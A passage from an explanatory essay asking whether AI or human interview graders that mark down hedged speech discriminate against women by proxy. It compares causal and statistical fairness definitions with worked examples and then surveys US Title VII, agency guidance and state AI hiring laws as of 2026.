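Impression management includes flattery and talking up one's achievements, and leaving out "perhaps" is at most a small part of it. It is also uncertain whether such self-presentation makes interviews less valid. Melchers, Ingold and colleagues describe the evidence as limited in a chapter on the social side of employment interviews.

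Researchers could study hedging the way Heimann and Schmitz-Wilhelmy (2024) studied signs of authenticity for their paper *Observing Interviewees' Inner Self*. They looked for behaviour that makes a person seem authentic and examined how it related to performance in the interview and in the job. They explain that a cue that influences interview ratings but is unrelated to job performance is a source of error. The favoured wording in the Gates Foundation proposals may have been such a cue, since it didn't generally predict better research.

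### A test for evaluators

Until someone does that study, an evaluator can ask of each hedge whether it says anything about the skill being scored that the rest of the answer doesn't. In symbols, a hedge deserves no deduction if

E[*A* | *C*, *H*] = E[*A* | *C*]

Here *A* is the candidate's ability, *C* is the content of the answer and *H* is the hedging. The left side is the best estimate of ability given both the content and the hedging, and the right side is the best estimate given the content alone.

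Most of the hedges in the example about the slow web page should not lower the score, because the exact load time and the successful repair are much better evidence of skill than the hedges.

The answer is different for a candidate who hasn't tried the repair and only says that an index "might" help. They could be guessing, or they could know that an index doesn't always work. The interviewer can ask how they would find out. A candidate who describes a sensible check has shown the skill. If they can't describe one, they should lose marks for that rather than for the word "might". A deduction for hedging is fair if the skill is giving orders in an emergency, because the hedge is then part of the performance.

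An employer with enough records can apply the same test to its whole hiring process. One group of assessors scores transcripts after an editor has removed the hedges, and someone else counts the hedges in the originals. If adding the count to the content score doesn't improve predictions of job performance, the employer has no basis for marking down hedges. The employer should check this separately for women and men, because the same phrase may express doubt in one group and courtesy in the other.

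The employer can observe the performance of only the people it hired. Like the applicants in the Gates study who were funded despite unpopular wording, people hired despite hedging may be unusually strong, so hedging could look less harmful than it is. The employer could largely avoid this problem by hiring one intake based on the edited transcripts alone.

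## When does the fairness literature call a criterion discrimination by proxy?

Fairness researchers disagree on how to define discrimination by proxy. Under some definitions, any penalty for hedging counts if women hedge more than men. Under others, it counts only if hedging predicts gender well, or only if the grader relies on hedges because of what they reveal about gender. Under this last definition, one grader may discriminate by proxy while another who deducts the same points for the same words does not.

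### Why deleting gender is not enough

The simplest rule is to keep the protected characteristic out of the data. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues call this "fairness through unawareness" (*Counterfactual Fairness*, 2017). A grader that isn't given a candidate's gender satisfies the rule, however heavily it penalises hedges. Kusner and colleagues think the rule has a clear shortcoming, because other data can still indicate the characteristic that was removed. Anonymous proposals at the Gates Foundation still produced a gender gap.

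Barocas and Selbst trace the problem to choices that people make before a system scores anyone. People choose the label, which is what the software learns to predict. An employer looking for good workers might use supervisors' ratings, and if the supervisors underrated women, the software will learn to do the same. People also choose the features, which are the information the software gets about each person. A transcript shows how often a candidate said "I think" but not whether their repair lasted, so the software may rely on the words instead.

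Proxies cause problems even when the label and features are sensible, because information that helps predict good work may also reveal group membership. Barocas (2019), in *How Machines Learn to Discriminate*, calls this a redundant encoding. He points out that there is no obvious way to decide how strong a feature's correlation with group membership must be to be worrying, or how relevant the feature must be to justify using it anyway. The formal definitions differ largely in how they answer these two questions.

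### Three graders

A causal graph is a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. A simple one for hedging has five arrows:

- gender → hedging
- skill → hedging
- skill → content of the answers
- content → score
- hedging → score

The graph has no arrow from gender to skill, so it assumes that women and men are equally skilled on average. It also has no direct arrow from gender to the score, because the grader sees only an anonymous transcript. As in the earlier example, women average 22 hedges per interview and men 20. The graph also assumes that less skilled candidates hedge a little more, which nobody has established for job interviews.

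Now imagine three graders that all mark hedges down:

- The **copying grader** learned from human raters who disliked hedges, whoever used them. It deducts 0.1 points per hedge.
- The **gender-inferring grader** learned from raters who gave women lower marks. It uses hedges to estimate how likely the candidate is to be a woman, and deducts more as that probability rises.
- The **skill-predicting grader** learned from records of how well people did the job. It deducts 0.04 points per hedge because people who hedged more did slightly worse.

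A deduction of 0.04 was fair according to the formula for the score gap, but in this graph it leaves women 0.08 points behind equally skilled men. The same number of hedges indicates a different level of skill depending on the writer's sex. For example, 22 hedges suggest average skill in a woman but slightly below-average skill in a man.

### Comparing women's and men's results

Some definitions need only statistics. Demographic parity requires women's and men's scores to have the same distribution:

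P(*score* | woman) = P(*score* | man)

All three graders fail, since women hedge more and lose points for it. Many people find this definition too strict because it ignores any good reason for a difference. Conditional statistical parity allows for such reasons by comparing only people who are alike in some set of legitimate factors, *L*:

P(*selected* | *L*, woman) = P(*selected* | *L*, man)

Much can depend on *L*. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, recount that graduate programmes at the University of California, Berkeley, accepted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants in the 1970s. The gap vanished within departments, because more women had applied to departments that were harder to get into, so the university passes if department is a legitimate factor.

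For hedging, whether a grader passes depends on the choice of *L*. If *L* is skill, all three graders fail, because a woman scores lower than an equally skilled man. If *L* is the whole transcript, hedges included, all three pass, because identical transcripts get identical scores. Even the grader that infers gender passes, although it marks candidates down for seeming to be women.

### Imagining the same person as a man

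Kusner and colleagues proposed a definition that compares people with themselves. A score is counterfactually fair if it would have had the same distribution had the person belonged to another group:

P(*score* if woman | what we know) = P(*score* if man | what we know)

"What we know" covers the person's actual gender and other observed features. For a woman who used 23 hedges, an analyst first works out from the graph that gender added two of them and that her skill and personal habits account for the other 21. The analyst then changes her gender to male, keeps her skill and habits the same, and recalculates everything that gender affects, which gives 21 hedges. The copying grader would have given this person 0.2 points more as a man, so it is unfair. The skill-predicting grader fails by 0.08 points, and the gender-inferring grader also fails.

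*The Pursuit of Fairness in Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), a survey, misdescribes counterfactual fairness as making the same prediction for people with the same relevant features but different protected attributes. All three graders meet that description if the relevant features include hedges. They fail Kusner and colleagues' definition, because changing a person's gender also changes how much that person hedges.

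Kusner and colleagues give an example that closely resembles the skill-predicting grader. Suppose aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents, while members of one race also prefer red cars but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. An insurer that charges more for red cars is using a real sign of risk, but it overcharges careful drivers of that race. In a simple linear model, the insurer can fix this by *including* race in the calculation, because it can then tell how much of the preference for red comes from race and how much from aggression.

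The same repair would work for hedging. If the grader had each candidate's gender, it could subtract two hedges from every woman's count before making deductions. The adjusted count would depend only on skill and personal habit, which gender doesn't affect, so a score based on it would be counterfactually fair. But the employer would then give a woman and a man different scores for identical transcripts, which many people would also call discrimination.

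*Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (2022) argues that counterfactual fairness is much less distinctive than it seems. In the graph for hedging, for example, nothing causes gender, and women and men have the same mix of skill and habits. So if changing gender never changes anyone's score, women and men must have the same distribution of scores, which is demographic parity.

The imaginary man is also hard to specify. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) points out that someone must choose which imaginary worlds to consider and what makes one of them close to the real world. For example, they would have to decide whether this man would have entered the same profession and faced the same interview questions. That decision could change whether he hedges more or less than the real person, as the topic changed who hedged more in Palomares's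 emails.

### Proxies and resolving variables

Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, avoid this difficulty by changing the proxy instead of the person's gender. They define proxy discrimination with an intervention, written "do", which sets something to a chosen value regardless of what would normally determine it. A grader does not discriminate through hedging if, for any two amounts of hedging *h* and *h*′,

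P(*score* | do(*hedging* = *h*)) = P(*score* | do(*hedging* = *h*′))

This differs from comparing people who hedge a lot with people who hedge little, because those people may also differ in skill. All three graders fail because adding hedges to a transcript lowers the scores they give.

The equation applies only if someone has labelled hedging a proxy. Kilbertus and colleagues describe a proxy as a variable that gender affects and that we think should not influence the decision. A resolving variable is one that gender affects in a way we accept as non-discriminatory, such as the choice of department at Berkeley. A score shows unresolved discrimination if a path of arrows leads from gender to the score without passing through a resolving variable. In the hedging graph, the only path from gender to the score passes through hedging, so if hedging is a resolving variable, all three graders are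 acceptable.

The labels also reflect where the burden of proof lies. Under what Kilbertus and colleagues call the skeptic viewpoint, every path from gender to the score is suspect unless a resolving variable justifies it. Under the benevolent viewpoint, every path is acceptable unless it goes through a proxy. An employer who thinks "clear communication" is part of the job will tend to call hedging a resolving variable, and a critic will call it a proxy. Collecting more scores can't settle the disagreement. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that purely statistical criteria can't generally detect unresolved discrimination, because two different causal graphs can produce identical data.

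Their method also shows why hiding the hedges may not work. Suppose a grader can't see the hedges but deducts 0.02 points per word for wordiness, and each hedge adds two words. A hedge still costs 0.04 points. A grader that knows the number of hedges can avoid this by applying the deduction to

*words* − 2 × *hedges*

The corrected length no longer depends on hedging. A grader that is blind to hedges can't make this correction.

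### Looking for gender inside the program

*Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) gives a definition that, unlike the earlier ones, depends on how well hedging predicts gender. A program has "proxy use" of gender if a result it computes between its inputs and its decision is strongly associated with gender and influences the final output. The result has influence if changing it can change the output while the other inputs stay the same.

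They illustrate the idea with a bank that doesn't ask about race. In one version, the bank lends only in mostly white postcodes, which is proxy use. In another, it chooses a mixture of white and Black postcodes unrelated to race. Postcodes could still reveal race, but the bank doesn't use them that way, so this isn't proxy use. In a third version, the bank hides its proxy use. It favours white postcodes but also offers loans to people with little interest in one, so that race and loan offers are no longer associated. Comparing outcomes wouldn't expose this, but inspecting the program that makes the lending decisions would.

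The association has to work in both directions. Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, explains this with lockers at a gym. If women and men have separate locker rooms, a locker number reveals a person's sex, but a person's sex doesn't reveal which locker they use. The room is a two-way proxy and the locker isn't. Datta and colleagues measure the association as

1 − [*E*(*P* | *G*) + *E*(*G* | *P*)] / *E*(*P*, *G*)

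*E* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. *E*(*P* | *G*) is the uncertainty about the proxy once gender is known, *E*(*G* | *P*) is the uncertainty about gender once the proxy is known, and *E*(*P*, *G*) is the uncertainty about both together. The result is 0 if the two are unrelated and 1 if each determines the other.

With equal numbers of women and men and equal error rates, the 53% accuracy estimated earlier for guessing sex from hedging alone gives an association of only about 0.001, while the résumé classifier's 81% accuracy gives about 0.18. A threshold of 0.1, for example, would therefore flag a grader that inferred gender from a whole résumé but not one that inferred it from hedges.

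Datta and colleagues do not treat every use of a proxy as discrimination. They leave it to a person or body to decide which uses are, instead of defining this mathematically, partly because the law sometimes excuses a proxy that a business needs.

An average measure of association can also miss a small but revealing part of the data. Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, proposes looking for the values of a feature at which one group is most concentrated. The author works at the lender Upstart and tested the method on synthetic and public data, not interviews. The method flags a feature if the group's share at some value, or in some range of values, reaches a threshold:

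*T* = *B*π / (1 − π + *B*π)

Here π is the group's share of all applicants, and *B* is how many times more common that value must be among the group's members than among other people. The threshold adjusts to the group's size, whereas a fixed threshold of 95% would require a *B* of 19 for a group that makes up half of applicants and about 614 for one that makes up 3%.

If half the applicants are women and an employer sets *B* at 3, the threshold is 75%. Even among the 5% of people who hedge most, about 62% would be women, assuming hedging follows a bell curve for each sex and the average difference in tentative language is the one Leaper and Robnett found. Hedging as a whole would therefore pass. A particular phrase could still fail if, for example, women made up 80% of the people who used it.

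### Why the grader finds hedges useful

Prince and Schwarcz (2020), in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, call a neutral practice that harms a protected group proxy discrimination only if its usefulness to the decision-maker comes at least partly from the fact that it disproportionately harms that group. This can happen because the decision-maker wants to exclude the group, as when American banks refused to serve Black neighbourhoods. It can also happen unintentionally, when membership of the group helps predict something the decision-maker legitimately wants to know and no other available information predicts it equally well.

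Their main example is a life insurer whose software charges more to members of a certain Facebook group. The group campaigns for African Americans to have better access to tests for BRCA gene variants, which strongly predict some cancers. The software uses membership as a proxy for genetic risk. If it had everyone's genetic data, membership would probably stop predicting claims. But the software probably doesn't use membership as a proxy for race, even if Black customers pay more as a result, because membership would predict claims just as well if the software had data on everyone's race.

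An employer can apply the same test by adding gender to the data. If *Y* is what the grader learned to predict, hedging was useful only as a guide to gender when

E[*Y* | *hedging*, *gender*] = E[*Y* | *gender*]

The gender-inferring grader meets this condition. Its raters marked women down, so hedges don't improve its predictions once sex is included as an input. The skill-predicting grader does not meet it. Hedges still predict performance among women and among men, slightly better than before because the difference between the sexes no longer obscures the relationship. The copying grader doesn't meet it either, because its raters disliked hedges from everyone.

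The label matters here too. Suppose the records of job performance are ratings by supervisors who undervalue women. Hedging would then predict those ratings partly through skill and partly through gender. Because Prince and Schwarcz's definition includes the words "at least in part", even the skill-predicting grader would count as discriminating by proxy. It would not count under a US Federal Reserve definition described by Sharma, which requires a proxy to predict the outcome *only* through its association with the group.

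### How the verdicts differ

In this table, "yes" means that the grader violates the definition:

| Definition | Copying | Gender-inferring | Skill-predicting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unawareness | No | No | No |
| Demographic parity | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Conditional parity for equally skilled people | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Conditional parity for identical transcripts | No | No | No |
| Counterfactual fairness | Yes | Yes | Yes |
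| Proxy discrimination, if hedging is a proxy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Unresolved discrimination, if hedging is resolving | No | No | No |
| Proxy use, with a threshold of 0.1 | No | No | No |
| Usefulness that comes from the link with gender | No | Yes | No |

In most rows, the verdict is the same for all three graders. It depends on whether the person applying the definition accepts hedging as a reason for a lower score, or on how closely hedging tracks gender, and not on why the grader penalises hedges. People who want identical transcripts to get identical scores will approve of all three graders, but anyone who wants equal scores for equally skilled candidates will reject them all. Both are reasonable ideas of equal treatment, and no grader that penalises hedges can satisfy both when women hedge more for reasons unrelated to skill.

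The grader that infers gender from hedges does not count as proxy use, because hedges are weak evidence of gender. This is the most surprising result, since that grader seems the worst of the three. It would count if the grader combined hedges with enough other clues. Requiring strong evidence of gender is sensible for an auditor who has to decide which of a hundred features to investigate, but less so for a candidate who lost points for seeming to be a woman.

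Only Prince and Schwarcz's definition distinguishes the graders by their reasons. Tschantz gives an example that supports this distinction. A test for the gene variant that causes sickle cell anaemia correlates with race, but a doctor would use it to predict the disease. It would be odd to call the test a proxy for race, because it is useful for what it reveals about the disease. If hedges do reveal skill, the grader that predicts skill has a similar defence.

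The copying grader gets the same verdict, although it has no such defence, since it penalises hedges only because its raters did. Suppose the raters first disliked hedges because they thought of them as women's talk, and then applied the same dislike to men. Hedges would still predict the raters' marks after the employer added gender to the data, so the test would not detect that the dislike began as prejudice against women's speech. Prince and Schwarcz would still recognise the harm as possible disparate impact, because they treat unintentional proxy discrimination as only one kind of disparate impact.

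Tschantz compares many of these definitions and concludes that none is clearly correct. He breaks them into elements, such as whether a feature can reveal the group, whether the model uses the feature, and whether it is used because it can reveal the group. The term fits better when more of these elements hold and when they hold more strongly. He also warns that a feature and a group can be uncorrelated in the world as a whole but strongly correlated in one city. Similarly, hedging might be a proxy for gender in interviews on some subjects but not on others.

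### What a matched-pair test can show

A matched-pair test is an intervention on the proxy. When a researcher adds hedges to an answer and leaves the rest alone, the hedges no longer depend on the candidate's skill or gender, as the "do" in Kilbertus and colleagues' equation requires. If the score changes, the grader discriminates through hedging under their definition, provided hedging counts as a proxy. The change also shows that hedging influences the score, which is half of what Datta and colleagues require.

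Edited transcripts don't show how strongly hedging and gender are associated, so they can't establish on their own that a grader violates counterfactual fairness. That also requires an estimate of how much gender changes hedging. If women and men hedged equally, a grader could deduct a whole point per hedge and still be counterfactually fair in this graph.

An ordinary matched-pair test can't distinguish the three graders either, since adding hedges lowers the score in each case. A researcher could separate the gender-inferring grader from the others by repeating the test with each candidate's gender stated in the prompt. If the grader was using hedges to infer gender, the penalty should largely disappear; otherwise, it should remain. Many audits swap only the names, which changes a different proxy and doesn't test hedging.

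### Which grader does a language model resemble?

Gender inference alone probably can't explain the penalty of two-thirds of a point that Kharchenko and colleagues found. Even if the models had treated every candidate who hedged as a woman and every other candidate as a man, they would have had to deduct that much for gender alone. Other experiments with names or stated genders found much smaller differences, or a preference for women. Those experiments used different models and tasks, but the contrast is large enough to suggest that most of the penalty is for hedging itself.

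Van Koevering and Field's experiment suggests the same, although it tested letter writing rather than interview grading. If the softer register had affected GPT-4's letters mainly by signalling gender, adding a name to the request should have weakened the effect, but it stayed about the same.

Models may still infer who is speaking in other situations. *DAIQ* (2025) tests whether they infer demographics from the style of apparently neutral questions and then respond differently. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026) considers whether a conversation's topics reveal the user's background.

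Other researchers look inside the models, as Datta and colleagues recommend. This is harder than inspecting a bank's rule about postcodes, because a language model has no explicit variable for the probability that someone is a woman. *Tracing the Latent Threads* (2026) found that the models it studied spread information about race and ethnicity across many internal features. Direct statements and indirect cues also activated the features linked to stereotypes unevenly. An auditor who finds the feature that responds to "a Black patient" may therefore miss one that responds to dialect or place.

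*Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (2025) provides the closest parallel to hedging. The researchers looked for the internal features that contributed most to demographic bias when a model predicted people's professions. Five of these features responded to formal, academic or technical language. Switching off features of this kind reduced bias by 6% to 34%. The researchers conclude that the model had learned to associate formal language with competence, and competence with particular groups.

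The study did not test hedges, but if something similar happens with them, a grader could be partly copying and partly inferring. It might treat "I think" as a sign of incompetence without estimating the candidate's gender, yet have learned that association from text in which people described women as less competent. Prince and Schwarcz's definition would be hard to apply to such a grader, because adding the candidate's gender to the prompt wouldn't undo what the model had learned from the text.

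### Is gender separate from the way people speak?

Counterfactual fairness treats hedging as something separate from gender and caused by it. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think this is a mistake. They point out that causal graphs assume modularity, which means that one can, at least in principle, change one arrow without changing the others. In their view, many supposed effects of sex are part of what sex is as a social status, so changing them would change what it means to be a woman or a man.

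They explain this with the example of Catholicism. It makes little sense to ask what effect being Catholic has apart from the Pope, Sunday Mass and belief in the resurrection, because these help make Catholicism what it is. An individual Catholic can skip Mass. But if all Catholics gave up Mass and went to synagogue on Saturdays instead, "Catholic" would no longer mean the same thing, and there would be no reason to expect being Catholic to have the same effects.

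In another of Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's examples, an admissions officer rejects people with attached earlobes. This is irrational and perhaps unkind, but it is unlike sex discrimination because attached earlobes have no social meaning. It would be more like sex discrimination if people expected anyone with attached earlobes to study the humanities and avoid mathematics. They conclude that discrimination is wrong in a distinctive way because it acts on social meanings like these. A graph that separates a person's sex from its social meaning therefore leaves out what makes sex discrimination objectionable.

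Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's argument would make the copying grader look much worse if applied to hedging. If tentative speech is part of what people expect of a woman, as Robin Lakoff argued, a grader that penalises it is acting on gender, whether or not it infers who is a woman. The distinction between the copying and gender-inferring graders then matters less. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann add that acting on sex is not always wrong, so the skill-predicting grader might still be acceptable, but someone would have to defend it on moral grounds.

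One reply is that causal models can represent social construction if researchers state their assumptions. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) treats race as a high-level summary of lower-level features, while still allowing race itself to cause worse treatment. For hedging, a researcher could state that "gender" in the model consists of a person's name, manner of speaking and so on, so that changing someone's gender means changing all of these features together. This doesn't prove that the researcher chose the right features, but it lets critics dispute which ones belong.

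Another reply is to decide which arrows in a causal diagram are fair and measure only the effects that travel along the others. An essay in Phenomenal World (2019) argues that this only partly answers Kohler-Hausmann's earlier work. The method lets researchers include more of how gender shapes people's lives, but they still have to draw gender as a separate point with arrows coming out of it.

Some social scientists avoid intervening on race or sex by studying what the evaluator perceives. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, object that perceptions of race are often bound up with perceptions of other things that matter to the decision. Similarly, an interviewer might think "I think" sounds unsure partly because a woman said it, rather than noticing her sex and her uncertainty separately.

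The matched-pair test largely survives the objection because it changes words such as "perhaps", which anyone can add or remove. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that researchers can change such features for individuals, but deny that this isolates the feature from its social meaning. So the test can show that a grader deducts 0.1 points per hedge, but not whether the deduction is sex discrimination.

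Hedging is also probably not as central to gender as the Pope is to Catholicism, since women and men differ so little in how much they hedge. But Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's argument depends on what people associate with women as well as on what women do, and evaluators could still hear hedging as feminine. Researchers could test this by asking people to guess each speaker's sex from hedged and plain versions of the same transcript.

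## What does discrimination law say about penalising a way of speaking?

Employers are generally free to penalise the way an applicant talks. Marking down hedges is unlawful only if it is connected to a protected characteristic such as sex, either because it disadvantages women without a good enough reason or because the employer does it on account of sex. American, EU and British law recognise both kinds of claim but differ on how much an applicant must prove and how good the employer's reason must be.

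Suppose the candidate who gave the hedged answer about the slow web page is a woman, and an employer rejected her because a model gave her transcript a low score. The model scored 1,000 women and 1,000 men and, as in the earlier worked example, passed 90 women and 110 men. She finds out that the model lowers scores for hedging, and she sues.

### The claim under Title VII

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 is the main American statute on job discrimination. The Supreme Court first recognised disparate impact under it in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). The power company required certain workers to have finished high school or passed a general intelligence test. Both requirements excluded more Black workers than white ones, and neither had much to do with how well people did the job. The Supreme Court ruled for the workers even though the lower courts had found no intent to discriminate.

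In *Wards Cove v. Atonio* (1989), the Court made these claims harder to win. Congress partly reversed that decision in the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which also wrote disparate impact into the statute. The law firm Hinckley Allen, in *DOJ and EEOC Shake Up Employment Discrimination Landscape*, summarises the resulting test in three steps:

1. The applicant shows that a particular practice has a disparate effect.
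2. The employer shows that the practice is related to the particular job and meets the standard of "business necessity".
3. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by identifying an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact.

The claimant first has to identify the practice she is challenging, which could be the deduction for hedges or the whole score. The 1991 Act lets her treat a decision-making process as one practice if its parts can't be separated for analysis. A language model's scoring may well meet that condition, because the score doesn't come with a breakdown of the points deducted for each hedge.

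Her statistics are weak. Women passed at 0.82 times the rate of men, just above four-fifths, and with 2,000 applicants the difference is not statistically significant (*z* = 1.49). If the employer had used the model on ten groups of this size with the same result in each, *z* would be about 4.7 and chance would not plausibly explain the gap. The employer could still argue that the gap was too small to matter. The four-fifths rule wouldn't settle that argument, because it is a guideline for federal agencies. Judges don't have to follow it and often give more weight to statistical significance.

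Showing that women did better later in the process would not help the employer. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), about 54% of Black candidates for promotion passed a written test, compared with about 80% of white candidates. The state then promoted a larger share of the Black candidates than of the white ones. The Supreme Court held that this didn't excuse the test, because Title VII protects the individuals the test excluded. Federal agencies may choose not to pursue an employer whose final figures look balanced, but a rejected applicant can still sue.

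Nobody seems to have shown that candidates who hedge do worse at their jobs, but at the second step the employer may only need to defend the score as a whole. A score could predict job performance because it mostly reflects the content of the answers, even if the deduction for hedges makes the prediction slightly worse. The claimant would then need the third step, where she could propose the same model without the deduction and show that it predicts performance equally well and passes more women.

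In the United States, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to adjust scores on employment tests, or use different pass marks, on the basis of sex. An employer who subtracted two hedges from every woman's count would satisfy the definition of counterfactual fairness, but would probably break this law if the interview counts as a test. The employer could legally ignore everyone's hedges instead.

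Even a successful claimant might recover little. Title VII allows back pay and court orders in disparate-impact cases, but not the compensatory and punitive damages available for intentional discrimination. That makes it harder to pay for the lawyers and statisticians such a case needs.

### What federal agencies have stopped doing

The claimant is unlikely to get much help from federal agencies. On 23 April 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing agencies to "deprioritize enforcement" of disparate-impact rules, as the law firm Benesch reports. The EEOC responded with a memo in September. According to Bloomberg Law's *EEOC to Close Workers’ Disparate Impact Job Bias Charges* (2025), staff had until the end of that month to close nearly all charges based only on unintentional discrimination, and then had to send the workers letters giving them 90 days to sue.

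One of those workers, an Amazon delivery driver named Leah Cross, challenged the policy. She had complained that strict quotas made it hard to stop for the toilet and that this affected women more than men. National Law Review's *Final Impact?* (2025) reports that the EEOC interviewed Cross in January 2025 and dismissed her charge in September. She then sued the agency. Bloomberg Law's *EEOC Wins Dismissal of Amazon Worker’s Disparate Impact Lawsuit* (2025) reports that a federal judge ruled in November that she had no standing because she had not shown an injury that the court could remedy. The decision did not prevent her from suing Amazon.

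The EEOC had made the use of AI in recruitment an enforcement priority, but Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) points out that the order also makes it difficult to investigate technology that discriminates unintentionally. Such technology includes a model that penalises everyone's hedges, with no instruction about sex.

In June 2026, the Justice Department went further and challenged the usual reading of the statute. Its Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, concluded that disparate-impact liability should reach only practices that suggest a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) sets three limits:

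- Employers need only a rational business reason for a practice, and common selection procedures are presumptively job-related.
- The applicant must prove that the particular practice caused the gap, and not some other factor.
- The applicant must produce evidence of an alternative that serves the employer just as well, including on cost.

On this reading the claimant would almost certainly lose. The employer could plausibly argue that engineers need to communicate clearly, and would not need a study showing that hedging predicts anything. If it was debatable whether her alternative worked equally well, the employer would win that point too.

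The office mainly argues that employers who fear a lawsuit over unequal results will make decisions by race to avoid one. It cites *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which New Haven threw out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done better. The Supreme Court held that this was itself discrimination, since the city lacked strong evidence that it would have been liable if it had used the results. The worry is reasonable, but it applies less well to hedging. An employer can stop deducting points for "I think" without looking at anyone's sex, and the change would also help men who hedge.

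The opinion is also hard to reconcile with *Griggs*, where the Supreme Court imposed liability although the lower courts had found no discriminatory intent. The office replies that intent was a serious possibility, because Duke Power had segregated its jobs by race and introduced a new test requirement on the day Title VII took effect. But the Court did not base its decision on a suspected motive. Congress also stated in the 1991 Act that it was restoring the concepts of business necessity and job-relatedness from *Griggs* and other cases before *Wards Cove*. The office relies heavily on recent housing and voting rights cases for its more lenient standard. Much of its constitutional argument concerns race, but the Supreme Court reviews official distinctions by sex less strictly.

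The opinion guides federal agencies, but courts can disagree with it. Benesch expects more private claims now that the EEOC has closed its own cases, but also expects their chances of success to fall.

### The four-fifths rule in late 2026

The four-fifths rule is part of the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978. Under the guidelines, an employer whose procedure has an adverse impact must produce evidence that the procedure is valid. The Office of Legal Counsel counts 34 "essential" documentation requirements for a study that compares scores with job performance, and considers the whole scheme unconstitutional. The office's detailed objections concern validation, not the four-fifths threshold.

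The opinion did not repeal the guidelines. National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) lists January 2027 as the planned effective date of the EEOC's rescission, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* describes a proposal to rescind decades-old hiring guidelines, sent to the White House for review. On that timetable, the four-fifths rule would formally remain in place through December 2026, although the EEOC, the agency best known for using it, has stopped pursuing the disparate-impact cases it was meant for.

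Rescission would reduce the pressure from regulators on employers to validate their procedures, but employers would also lose an officially approved method of defending them. National Law Review advises employers to keep their validation records because courts may go on using the guidelines' principles, which draw on decades of research and earlier rulings. The EEOC's action would not bind other agencies, and the proposal to drop the record-keeping requirements is moving separately and more slowly.

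Other agencies have made similar changes. The federal government's personnel office removed references to the guidelines from its hiring rules, effective 31 July, but still requires selection procedures to be job-related (NT Lakis, *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*). The Federal Trade Commission gave up disparate-impact cases in August (Appel, *FTC pares back disparate impact*, 2026). In October, the EEOC voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on screening applicants with criminal histories (Colvin, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*, 2026).

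### Suing the software company, and state law

The claimant might prefer to sue the company that made the model, since it may have supplied the same model to many employers. *Mobley v. Workday* is the leading case on whether she can. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than a hundred jobs with employers that used Workday's software and was rejected every time. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied.

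In July 2024, a federal judge in California let the disparate-impact claims go ahead on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent by screening applicants for them. In May 2025, the judge gave preliminary approval for other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim. Neither ruling decided that the software discriminated. The age claim has an advantage over a sex claim because it falls under a separate statute, which the Office of Legal Counsel expressly left out of its opinion.

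State law may be more useful to her than federal law. California's rules on automated decisions in employment, which took effect in October 2025, define a proxy as a characteristic or category "closely correlated" with a protected one. Hedging is probably not that closely correlated with sex. But the rules also cover systems with a disparate impact, whether or not a proxy is involved, and under them software that analyses tone of voice may discriminate. Whether an employer tried to test for bias can count as evidence.

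Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in hiring if it has the effect of discriminating against a protected group. The law names only one proxy, the ZIP code, so someone penalised for a way of speaking would have to rely on the discriminatory effect. New Jersey's detailed disparate-impact rules, adopted in December 2025, also apply to automated hiring tools.

Colorado's 2024 AI Act required developers and employers to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. In 2025, legislators couldn't agree on how to revise it and postponed its start from February to June 2026. Only the state's attorney general could enforce the 2024 version, so rejected applicants couldn't sue under it. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and criticised Colorado's in particular. An executive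 order can't repeal a state law, but a successful lawsuit could block one.

New York City requires an annual bias audit of many automated hiring tools. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor calculates the ratio between the shares of women and men who score above the median. In the earlier calculation, when hedging had a weight of 0.5, that ratio was 0.91, but the ratio for scoring in the top 1% was 0.74. An employer that interviews only the highest scorers could therefore publish a reassuring audit while the hedging penalty had a much larger effect on who got an interview than the audit showed.

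### When the penalty becomes sex stereotyping

The claimant would have a different and stronger case if the employer had treated her hedges differently because she is a woman. The key precedent is *Price Waterhouse v. Hopkins* (1989). Ann Hopkins was the only woman among 88 candidates for partnership at an accounting firm, and had helped win a contract worth about $25 million. Some partners considered her too aggressive. One advised her to walk, talk and dress "more femininely", wear make-up and have her hair styled.

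Six justices agreed that such remarks could be evidence of sex discrimination. Justice Brennan's main opinion described a catch-22 for women whose job requires them to be aggressive but whose employer objects to aggressive women. Psychologists studied the same double bind in Carli's experiments and later ones. Congress settled part of the standard of proof in 1991, and an applicant now has to show only that sex was a motivating factor, even if the employer also had other reasons.

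Any of three changes to the facts would make the hedging case one of this kind. The model might deduct more for a woman's hedge than for the same hedge from a man. An interviewer might overlook hedging in men but write that the claimant "sounds like a nervous girl". Or the employer might penalise women who don't hedge because it finds them abrasive. In each case, a man who used the same words would have been treated differently.

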